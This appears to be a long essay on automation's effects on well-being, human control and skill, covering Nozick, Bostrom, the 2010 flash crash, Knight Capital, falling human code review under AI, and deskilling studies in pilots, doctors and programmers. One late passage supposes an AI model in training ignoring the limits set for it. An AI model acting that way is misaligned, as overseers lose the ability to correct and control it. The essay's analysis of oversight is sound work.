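The sum also doesn't show who benefits and who dies. The people whom the system saves might live mostly in cities, while a failure might kill mostly villagers who live hours from the nearest hospital. One generation might enjoy 50 good years and leave the failure to the next. These differences wouldn't change the total, but the villagers and the next generation would have good reason to complain.

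It also leaves out consent. Placani (2016), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that intentionally imposing a risk on people who have not consented can both wrong and harm them. A government that adopts the system knows about the risk but does not intend it, so her argument may not apply here. The villagers could still fairly object that nobody asked them, but the 100 people who would die each year without the system have not consented to that either. A vote would help, although children and people not yet born could not take part.

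### Nozick's result machine

Someone could accept the benign view and still feel that a life in which machines did everything would lack something. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) explored what that might be in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They think they are writing a great novel or making a friend, but they are doing neither. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

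This is a poor model of automation, because the bread Ines eats is real. Nozick's *result machine* is a much closer one. It produces in the world any result its user would have produced, and adds her contribution to any joint effort, without deceiving her. Nozick spent only a sentence on it, but machines of this kind disturbed him because of "their living of our lives for us." Perhaps, he suggested, people want to live for themselves, in contact with reality, and no machine can do that for them.

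The University of Notre Dame's teaching page *The Experience Machine* combines Robert Nozick's imaginary machines. One machine could turn you into a talented doctor, the result machine could produce a cure for the common cold, and the experience machine could make you feel as if you had discovered the cure through your own research. The page asks whether this would be as valuable as actually training as a doctor and finding the cure. Most people would probably say no.

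They might lose that confidence if the disease were different. Suppose a fever is killing thousands of children, and a researcher leaves the result machine off for ten years so that she can find the cure herself. That would be monstrous. Doing the work herself may have some value, but far too little to outweigh the children's lives. Doing the work oneself can matter more when nobody urgently needs the result, as with a novel or a garden. The machine also cannot provide some of the things people want. A climber who wants to have climbed a mountain, for example, would not get that by having the machine put her on the summit.

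Refusing a machine is also weak evidence if people refuse whatever is unfamiliar. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 8*, gives the reply that people turn down the experience machine out of a bias towards the life they already have. Ines might turn down a life of ploughing and baking for the same reason. Nozick later asked readers who would plug in to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse, before a theory that only experience matters changed their minds (*The Examined Life*, 1989). That is a fair request, but the first impulse may itself come from the same bias.

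### Achievement and games

Danaher welcomes the end of work but thinks automating the rest of life threatens human well-being, partly because it blocks achievement. A doctor achieves something when she works out a rare diagnosis herself, but not when she clicks "accept" on a machine's correct diagnosis, even though her patient is just as well off. Danaher also fears that people will become passive recipients of well-being who no longer change anything themselves.

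Having a machine do the work blocks achievement, whether or not the person depends on the machine. Someone who uses the result machine out of laziness achieves nothing, although she could do the work herself, while a diabetic depends on insulin and may achieve a great deal. Dependence makes the loss worse when it removes the option of doing the work oneself, which matters even to people who rarely take it.

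Danaher considers two remedies. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, or retreat into virtual worlds and devote themselves to games. According to a review in the Dublin Review of Books, he prefers the games, partly because merging would make people too dependent on technology. This is a little odd, since the players would also depend on machines to feed them and run their virtual worlds. His other objection to merging is better, which is that people who merged with machines would still have to work.

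Games do provide a kind of achievement. Chess programs have long been able to beat any human player, yet people still study for years to improve and are rightly proud when they do. A win counts because the player earned it under the rules, even if a phone could have found better moves. But nobody else needed the win, so a doctor who used to save lives may find games a poor replacement for that work.

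### When no effort is needed

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an extreme case, a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom separates shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which machines can also do almost anything people might do for themselves, and do it better. Tiny robots could exercise a person's body while she slept, and machines could edit her brain so that she knew Greek without studying it. She could still go running, but she would not need to run to get fit.

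Nozick had noted the same difficulty in a footnote. Someone who used a machine once to become more capable would still have harder things to attempt, but if she could use it as often as she liked, until she found every task easy, she might have nothing left to do.

The writer Calum Chace doubts that people would ever run out of problems to solve, because every problem solved in the past has revealed several new ones. But new problems would give people something useful to do only if machines could not solve them too.

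Bostrom is fairly optimistic. He thinks machines could give people what he calls artificial purpose by setting them engaging challenges, and that life could be full of beauty and intense pleasure. He admits that on a prominent theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which redundant people could not do. But he asks why loving and appreciating what is good would not be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but incomplete, since Bostrom neither defends it systematically against rival theories nor explains how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of meaning. Without such an explanation, it is hard to tell whether life in his utopia would be better or only more pleasant.

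### Three theories of well-being

Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. On their view, Ines's dependence is not bad in itself, though boredom or worry would count against it. The result machine would be fine too, as long as its users enjoyed themselves.

On desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well when people get what they want. If Ines wants to feed her neighbours through her own work and the machines have left no need for it, her life goes worse in that respect, even if she is cheerful. It would not go worse in that respect if she had never wanted to feed them, so these theories make it too easy to improve people's lives by teaching them to want less. The Philosopher's *A Closer Look at Nozick's Experience Machine* (2015) raises a related objection, that addicts get what they want every time they take the drug, yet many of them describe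 their lives as miserable. So people may keep choosing a convenient machine even if it is not good for them. A defender of desire-satisfaction theories could count only what people would want after living with and without the machines, though Ines might still choose the machines.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Nozick's later view is similar, since he held that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it. An objective-list theorist can say that Ines misses something valuable even if she is happy and wants nothing more. Objective-list theories offer the best support for the idea that a life run by machines can be bad in itself, but that support depends on what is on the list and how much each item weighs. Health and long life surely belong there, so an objective-list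 theorist may well approve of a system that saves 100 lives a year, even if it leaves doctors with less to be proud of.

### What machines leave to people

Many activities are valuable whether or not they are useful. People still knit, row and grow tomatoes, though machines long ago made it unnecessary. Bostrom proposes a culture of leisure built around hobbies, art, sport, nature and conversation, and Hammerton finds his historical examples of it persuasive. People who no longer needed to work would have far more time for their own projects, so automation seems unlikely to mean less achievement for someone who now spends 40 hours a week packing boxes.

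Care also survives, at least in part. A dying man may want his daughter beside him however well a machine could nurse him, because he wants *her*. Strangers are easier to replace. A baker whose neighbours relied on her can go on baking after the machines arrive, and her neighbours may even prefer her bread, but nobody will go hungry if she stops. She is no longer needed, and baking as a hobby does not make up for that. Other people would be glad not to be needed. The only doctor on an island can hardly take a holiday, and she might be delighted if a machine could do her job.

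Pointing to hobbies and care is therefore a good reply to the claim that a life with machines must be empty. The reply is weaker where people lack the time, money or skill to take up anything else, or where someone else decides what they may do, as the Central Committee does in Forster's story.

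## Why decisions pass to machines without a decision to hand them over

Machines could have come to run Ines's town without anyone proposing that they should. The townspeople might have chosen a quicker oven, a cheaper way of ordering flour and a program that saved the clerk an hour a day, and noticed only later that machines were also choosing what to bake and for whom. In the drift argument, people let machines decide because the results are better. But people can also lose decisions they never meant to give up, because a machine acts before they can object, because they don't understand it well enough to correct it, or because they stop checking it for fear of losing business to a rival that checks less.

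### Speed

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the view that people can always intervene in what a machine does because they made it. He granted that people may, in principle, eventually understand any machine they build. But they may understand what it did only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. Similarly, a driver may react to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to develop in step with the machines' performance.

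Some of his evidence is weaker than his argument. He said draughts programs had escaped their programmers' fully effective control because they could beat the programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, but a programmer who loses at draughts can still switch off the computer.

Wiener's better comparison is with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. An operator with a working off switch is in much the same position if he can't tell when to use it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. A bottle factory is not especially fast, and the owner could have looked in the warehouse at any time. The danger depends on whether harm builds up faster than people find out about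 it and act.

Suppose a fault causes harm at a rate *r* per minute, and people need *n* minutes to notice it, *d* to diagnose it and *s* to stop it. The total harm is *r × (n + d + s)*. If a fault costs £1,000 a minute and the staff take 5, 20 and 5 minutes for these steps, the loss is £30,000. If the machine worked a hundred times faster and the staff were no quicker, the loss would be £3 million. Stopping the machine before diagnosing the fault would reduce that to £1 million.

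### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators of futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of it.

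At 2.32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, for which the company had used both human traders and programs that took price into account, had taken more than five hours.

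High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the first contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Such trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. Nobody at the fund had decided to sell faster as the price fell; they had only chosen what percentage of the trading volume the program should sell.

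The price of the contract fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. Then an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover. Nobody stopped the selling program, which kept running until about 2.51 p.m., when prices were already rising.

Individual shares had a separate crisis. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that people could decide whether to continue. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market, and with so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, which regulates brokers, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades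 made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier level.

The crash supports Wiener's point about speed, since much of the fall was over before anyone could have understood it. But people could undo some of the harm afterwards because a share trade is an entry in a record, which would not be true of a collision between two driverless lorries.

### Complexity

Wiener also thought that automatic programming leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps a machine takes to reach its conclusions. Ordinary software also becomes harder to understand as it ages. Adding to a working system is usually cheaper than rebuilding it, so people keep adding. Each of them knows one part, and nobody tests every combination of old and new. When the system goes wrong, the staff can see what it is doing but can't tell why.

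The broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, learned this on 1 August 2012. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years:

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
- In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.
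- In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.
- A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked his work, and no written procedure required a check.

When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old function. In response to 212 small orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market and made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

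The staff had warnings. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but employees did not generally read such messages. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account that combined trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the trading when the position passed it. Like Wiener's patients, the technicians were able to act but lacked the information to act well. While the system was still running, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

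Kaczynski's premise was that decisions would become too complex for people. The decisions at Knight were simple, since people had bought and sold shares for centuries without computers, but the machine had become hard to understand. The SEC also thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure, and that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. The staff could have disconnected it without knowing what Power Peg was. Knight's trouble therefore came at least as much from neglect as from complexity that nobody could have mastered.

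The rule that Knight broke was already in force. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010 to require brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and orders beyond their financial limits. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case under the rule. Knight also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

### Competition

Two hypothetical firms sell the same service, and each pays people to review its software's decisions before they take effect. The table shows one firm's yearly profit in millions of pounds, and the same figures apply to the other.

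| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 10 | 4 |
| Firm drops review | 14 | 7 |

If the rival keeps human review, the firm earns 14 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 7 by dropping it and 4 by keeping it. Dropping review pays better in both cases, and the rival can reason the same way. So both drop it and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The managers of both firms might believe in human review and still give it up.

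Now suppose a regulator fines a firm 5 for dropping review. A firm that drops review then earns 9 instead of 10 if its rival keeps it, and 2 instead of 4 if its rival drops it too. Both firms now do better to keep review, and neither pays the fine.

To keep both firms from dropping review, the fine has to be more than 4, and they must expect to pay it if they do. If the regulator catches only half of the firms that drop review, a fine of 5 costs them 2.5 on average, and both will drop review again. The fine would then have to be more than 8.

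The firms might also keep review without a regulator if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each firm keeps review only until the other drops it. A firm that drops it gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. If the firm values each year's profit at a fraction *f* of the previous year's, keeping review is more profitable when 3*f*/(1 − *f*) is greater than 4, or when *f* is above 4/7 (about 57 per cent). But each firm must be able to tell whether the other still reviews decisions properly, which is hard to do from outside.

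The basic model assumes that the firms care only about profit, know all the figures, choose once and at the same time, and cannot make a binding agreement. It treats review as all or nothing, though a real firm can reduce it month by month. It also assumes that review is worth more to the two firms together than it costs them, perhaps because errors by either one drive customers away from both. If the software made better decisions without review, both firms might earn 12 by dropping it, and they would have no dilemma. The table omits the effects on customers and bystanders, so even the outcome that suits both firms could be bad for everyone else.

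Knight does not fit the model well. Its own loss was nearly 40 times the regulator's penalty, so it already had a strong reason to check its software, but it still failed to. Fines work best on firms that know what they are risking. Countries that automate their weapons for fear of one another may face a similar dilemma, with no regulator to fine them.

### Code review in the age of AI

Software companies keep unusually good records of who checks what. A developer proposes a change in a *pull request*, and a colleague usually reads it before the company merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. They roughly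 doubled it in ten months. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, which implies that people still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

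The target was for output, and nobody needed to decide that people should review less. The reviewers probably had too much to read. They don't seem to have simply trusted the AI more. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. Late in the period, however, the company deliberately began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

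It is not clear that this did any harm. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Someone who welcomes automation could say that the lost reviews had not been worth much. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss some defects and reveal little about how hard the code will be to maintain. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so others may change more slowly. The study doesn't show that a rival's behaviour drove the change, so it is better evidence of how fast such a change can happen than of the two-firm model.

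Figures from other organisations are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very prolific people account for much of it. The number of review comments per thousand lines also fell for every kind of change, including those with no trace of AI.

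*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests that people made with AI in open-source projects drew no review or comment from anyone else. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The reverse was true for changes made without AI. Developers with little ownership presumably know the code least, so their work would seem to need the most checking.

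### Taking decisions back

People do sometimes take decisions back. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* records that the regulator approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares in June 2010, a month after the flash crash. These paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 per cent in the previous five. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* says that erroneous trades could trigger them. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a band of prices and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of that band.

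Circuit breakers for the whole market already existed in 2010, but the flash crash did not trigger them. The SEC approved changes to them in 2012, and *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) examines the four times they halted trading in March 2020. So this reversal lasted at least a decade, and the exchanges used the breakers when it mattered. Halts hurt investors who urgently need to trade. Pauses can also do damage if they are badly coordinated, as when so many firms withdrew at once in the flash crash.

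Circuit breakers return only a small part of the decision to people, since computers still do the trading and trigger the halt. But people choose the threshold in advance, when they have time to think, and a halt gives them time to look for the cause before more harm is done. This is a good answer to Wiener where people can say beforehand what trouble looks like and where stopping is safe. Stopping is safe for a stock exchange, which can close for 15 minutes, but not for an aircraft in flight.

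During the flash crash, some firms also went back to trading by hand when their automatic systems paused, according to MarketWatch's summary. Volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could follow only some of their usual shares. This worked in an emergency, but a firm that kept trading by hand would have had to give up much of its business or hire many more traders. Staff at the software company that He and colleagues studied would face a smaller version of this problem. To get back to reviewing 89 per cent of the company's changes without making fewer changes, they would have to review about a third more than they do now.

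Stopping a machine altogether can be a bigger setback. If an AI developer finds a model in training ignoring the limits set for it, and halts the training until it has better safeguards, it loses time and perhaps a planned release. If its rivals keep training, it is like the firm that keeps review while its competitor drops it, and its managers will be tempted to resume before the safeguards are ready. A rule requiring every developer to halt after such an incident would remove much of that temptation, as the fine does in the two-firm example.

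Even so, the developer would find it fairly easy to withdraw the model, because nobody outside the company uses it yet. Withdrawing one that hospitals or banks already depend on would be much harder.

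## Loss of skill

A hospital that wants to switch off a machine needs staff who can do the machine's work. If they have forgotten how, or never learned, the hospital's right to switch it off is of little use, and preparing a substitute may take years. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. It could leave people helpless even when the decisions are simple, whereas Kaczynski feared that decisions would become too complex for people to make.

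Experts who leave a task to a machine can lose the skill because they stop practising it, and novices who start out with the machine may never learn it. A society may also lose the people who could teach it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls this decline *enfeeblement*. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he estimates that people have devoted about a trillion person-years to learning and teaching the knowledge that keeps civilisation going. They had no choice, because only people could use that knowledge. Russell fears that people will have much less reason to learn it once machines can use it too.

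### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied operators in process industries such as chemicals, where computers had taken over much of the routine control. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she pointed out that designers who distrust operators and try to replace them still leave them any tasks that prove too hard to automate. The machine runs the plant in ordinary conditions, and the operators have to step in when something unusual goes wrong. They then face the hardest part of the job without the practice that the easy parts used to give them.

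Bainbridge argued that an expert operator who has only watched the controls for years may have become a beginner again. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level by hand with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth around the target. When the process starts to swing, the out-of-practice expert can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the controls. Controlling it then takes more skill than usual, and his has probably declined.

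Operators lose knowledge as well as manual skill. People recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom lessons replace poorly. An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing recently, and one who has to respond to a sudden alarm has little time to find out. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

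Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to workers. Manual control may also have given the operators useful practice.

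Her "final irony" is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. This spending could offset some of the savings from employing fewer staff. Her paper is mainly an argument, and it does not establish how quickly skills fade or which fade most.

### Pilots

Airline pilots are a good test case for loss of skill, since they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their working lives supervising an autopilot. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a study in which 16 airline pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation.

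Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as working out the next navigational step or recognising that an instrument had failed. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks, so whether the pilot is following what the autopilot does may matter more than whether it is on.

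Casner and colleagues tested only sixteen pilots, none of whom had taken the same tests earlier in their careers. The study could therefore show which skills were weak but not how much skill any pilot had lost. Still, the pattern should worry people who think of deskilling as a loss of manual skill, because supervising an automated system depends mostly on the skills that were weaker.

The accident that people most often cite as an example of lost skill is the crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, which investigates air accidents in France, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand at about 35,000 feet, at night. The readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the co-pilot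 at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never worked out that they were in a stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

This looks like a clear example of Bainbridge's argument, since the automation flew the easy hours and handed over control during a confusing emergency. But the BEA also found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. Both had thousands of hours in the air but had never properly acquired these skills, so the skills had not simply faded. Perhaps this was because the autopilot normally did this part of the flying and nobody thought the co-pilots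 would need to.

One accident cannot show that pilots would be safer with less automation. Fatal accidents per flight fell steeply over the decades in which cockpits became automated. Better engines, radar and training account for some of that decline, but automation surely accounts for a good deal of it too.

### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise turn into cancer. Computer programs can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors performed without such a program once they were used to having one.

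Four Polish clinics introduced the program in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without it. In the three months before the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had about 28 years' experience.

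The fall in adenoma detection is not conclusive evidence of lost skill. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, which allowed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those that used the AI program, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in detection after adjusting for age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had ordered the examination for more than a third of the patients. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

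The results on days when the program was running make this explanation more plausible. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on those days, a lower rate than they had achieved a few months earlier with no program, though the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such programs may look good in trials partly because they make doctors worse on the days without them. A change in patients would also have lowered both figures.

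A few doctors account for much of the fall in detection, which dropped by 15.1 points among the five women and by 2.9 points among the fourteen men. The rate fell most at the clinic where it had started highest, as one would expect if that clinic had just had an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter most for preventing cancer, did not change. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

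A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without a detection program, then with one, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

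| | Before the program | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did noticeably better or worse afterwards than at the start. But the trial did not rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some decline, and a few of them did fewer than 30 examinations in that phase.

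The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues think that deskilling may disappear once the program is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had perhaps stopped looking as hard, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect, and probably hadn't forgotten how to see an adenoma. The experienced Norwegians also seem to have gained nothing from the program, and people who barely use a tool are unlikely to lose much skill to it.

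*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal from one study, which seems about right. There is some evidence that experienced doctors who are used to working with a machine do worse without it, but very little that they lose the ability permanently.

### Students and programmers

The evidence about learners is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign some of them to use AI and then take it away. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with mathematics students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with ordinary ChatGPT,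 some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI.

According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a test taken without it. Students with a hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did as well on the test as those who had practised alone. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had tried to use the AI as a "crutch". The safeguards in the hint-giving version prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice produced no extra learning. A teacher judging by the practice sessions would have overestimated how much students had learned, and the students were also too optimistic about their own learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

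In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning at work by giving 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the rest 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

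The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is awkward, since people need that skill in order to check what an AI has written. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. After watching the screen recordings, they sorted the AI users into six groups:

| What people did with the AI | People | Average time | Average score |
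|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted in the result | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

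The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with. Even so, the table gives reason not to treat "using AI" as a single habit. The two who scored 86 per cent began much like the people who pasted in code, but asked a few questions afterwards. Most of those who used the AI thoughtfully learned about as much as people without it, but not clearly more.

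The quiz came right after the tasks, so it did not measure how much either group remembered a month later. The assistant was a chatbot that people had to ask for help, and Anthropic expects the effect on learning to be larger with newer tools that write and test code by themselves.

In early trial runs of Shen and Tamkin's study, around a third of the participants asked to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after a stricter warning. They were paid a flat fee and no doubt wanted to finish. Novices in a job also want to finish, and unlike the participants, they don't have anyone recording their screens.

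Other research has mostly reached similar conclusions. In a study by Wu and colleagues that Shen and Tamkin cite, AI helped people with writing tasks such as performance reviews, but the improvement did not last when they went on to other tasks alone. FutureEd discusses *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on mathematics students that had not yet been peer-reviewed. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. Some of this evidence comes from surveys, which, as Shen and Tamkin observe, cannot show whether AI weakened people's thinking or people who think less critically use AI more.

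Some people come to depend on AI without losing any skill. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not once it was gone. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants were no worse at data science than before. They might have learned some of it more slowly without AI, but most would probably never have tried.

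### Running out of teachers

A society would take decades to lose a skill completely, so for now the best way to estimate the loss is with arithmetic. Suppose a country has 900 specialists who can read scans without a machine. If their ages are spread evenly over a 30-year career, 30 retire each year, and the country normally trains 30 replacements. If machines then became very good and training stopped, 450 specialists would remain after 15 years, and nobody would feel a shortage because the machines would be doing the work.

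If training a specialist takes five years, and only working specialists can teach, the country has to restart training by year 25, five years before the last specialist retires. At that point 150 specialists are still working. If the country waits until year 28, 60 will remain, but the skill will still be lost because the last of them will retire before the first student is ready.

Retired specialists, textbooks and old films of experts at work could help. But Bainbridge's point about classroom lessons applies here, since people who learned about a skill from a book would have to rediscover much of it by practice. The country could avoid the problem fairly cheaply by training two or three specialists a year, provided that it kept funding the training and those few got enough practice.

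Software may offer an early test, because experienced programmers usually learned by doing the simple tasks that AI now does. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) is about one route into programming, Google Summer of Code, which pairs newcomers to open-source software with mentors. According to its subtitle, generative AI disrupts this route and makes mentors matter more. If newcomers arrive with finished code they do not understand, mentors have less to teach from and less reason to volunteer.

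### When a lost skill is a harm

Sailors once found their position from the sun and stars. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disable GPS. Losing the skill did most sailors little harm. Ships usually have radar, charts and a compass, and often a second satellite system, so their crews can tell that GPS is wrong without measuring the height of a star. The US Merchant Marine Academy had gone on teaching the subject, so the knowledge was still available when the Navy wanted to teach it again.

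A doctor's diagnostic skill lets them work without the software when it is unavailable and catch its mistakes when it is running. If the software misreads a scan and the doctor can't tell, there may be nothing else to catch the error, and the patient may find out only when the disease has spread.

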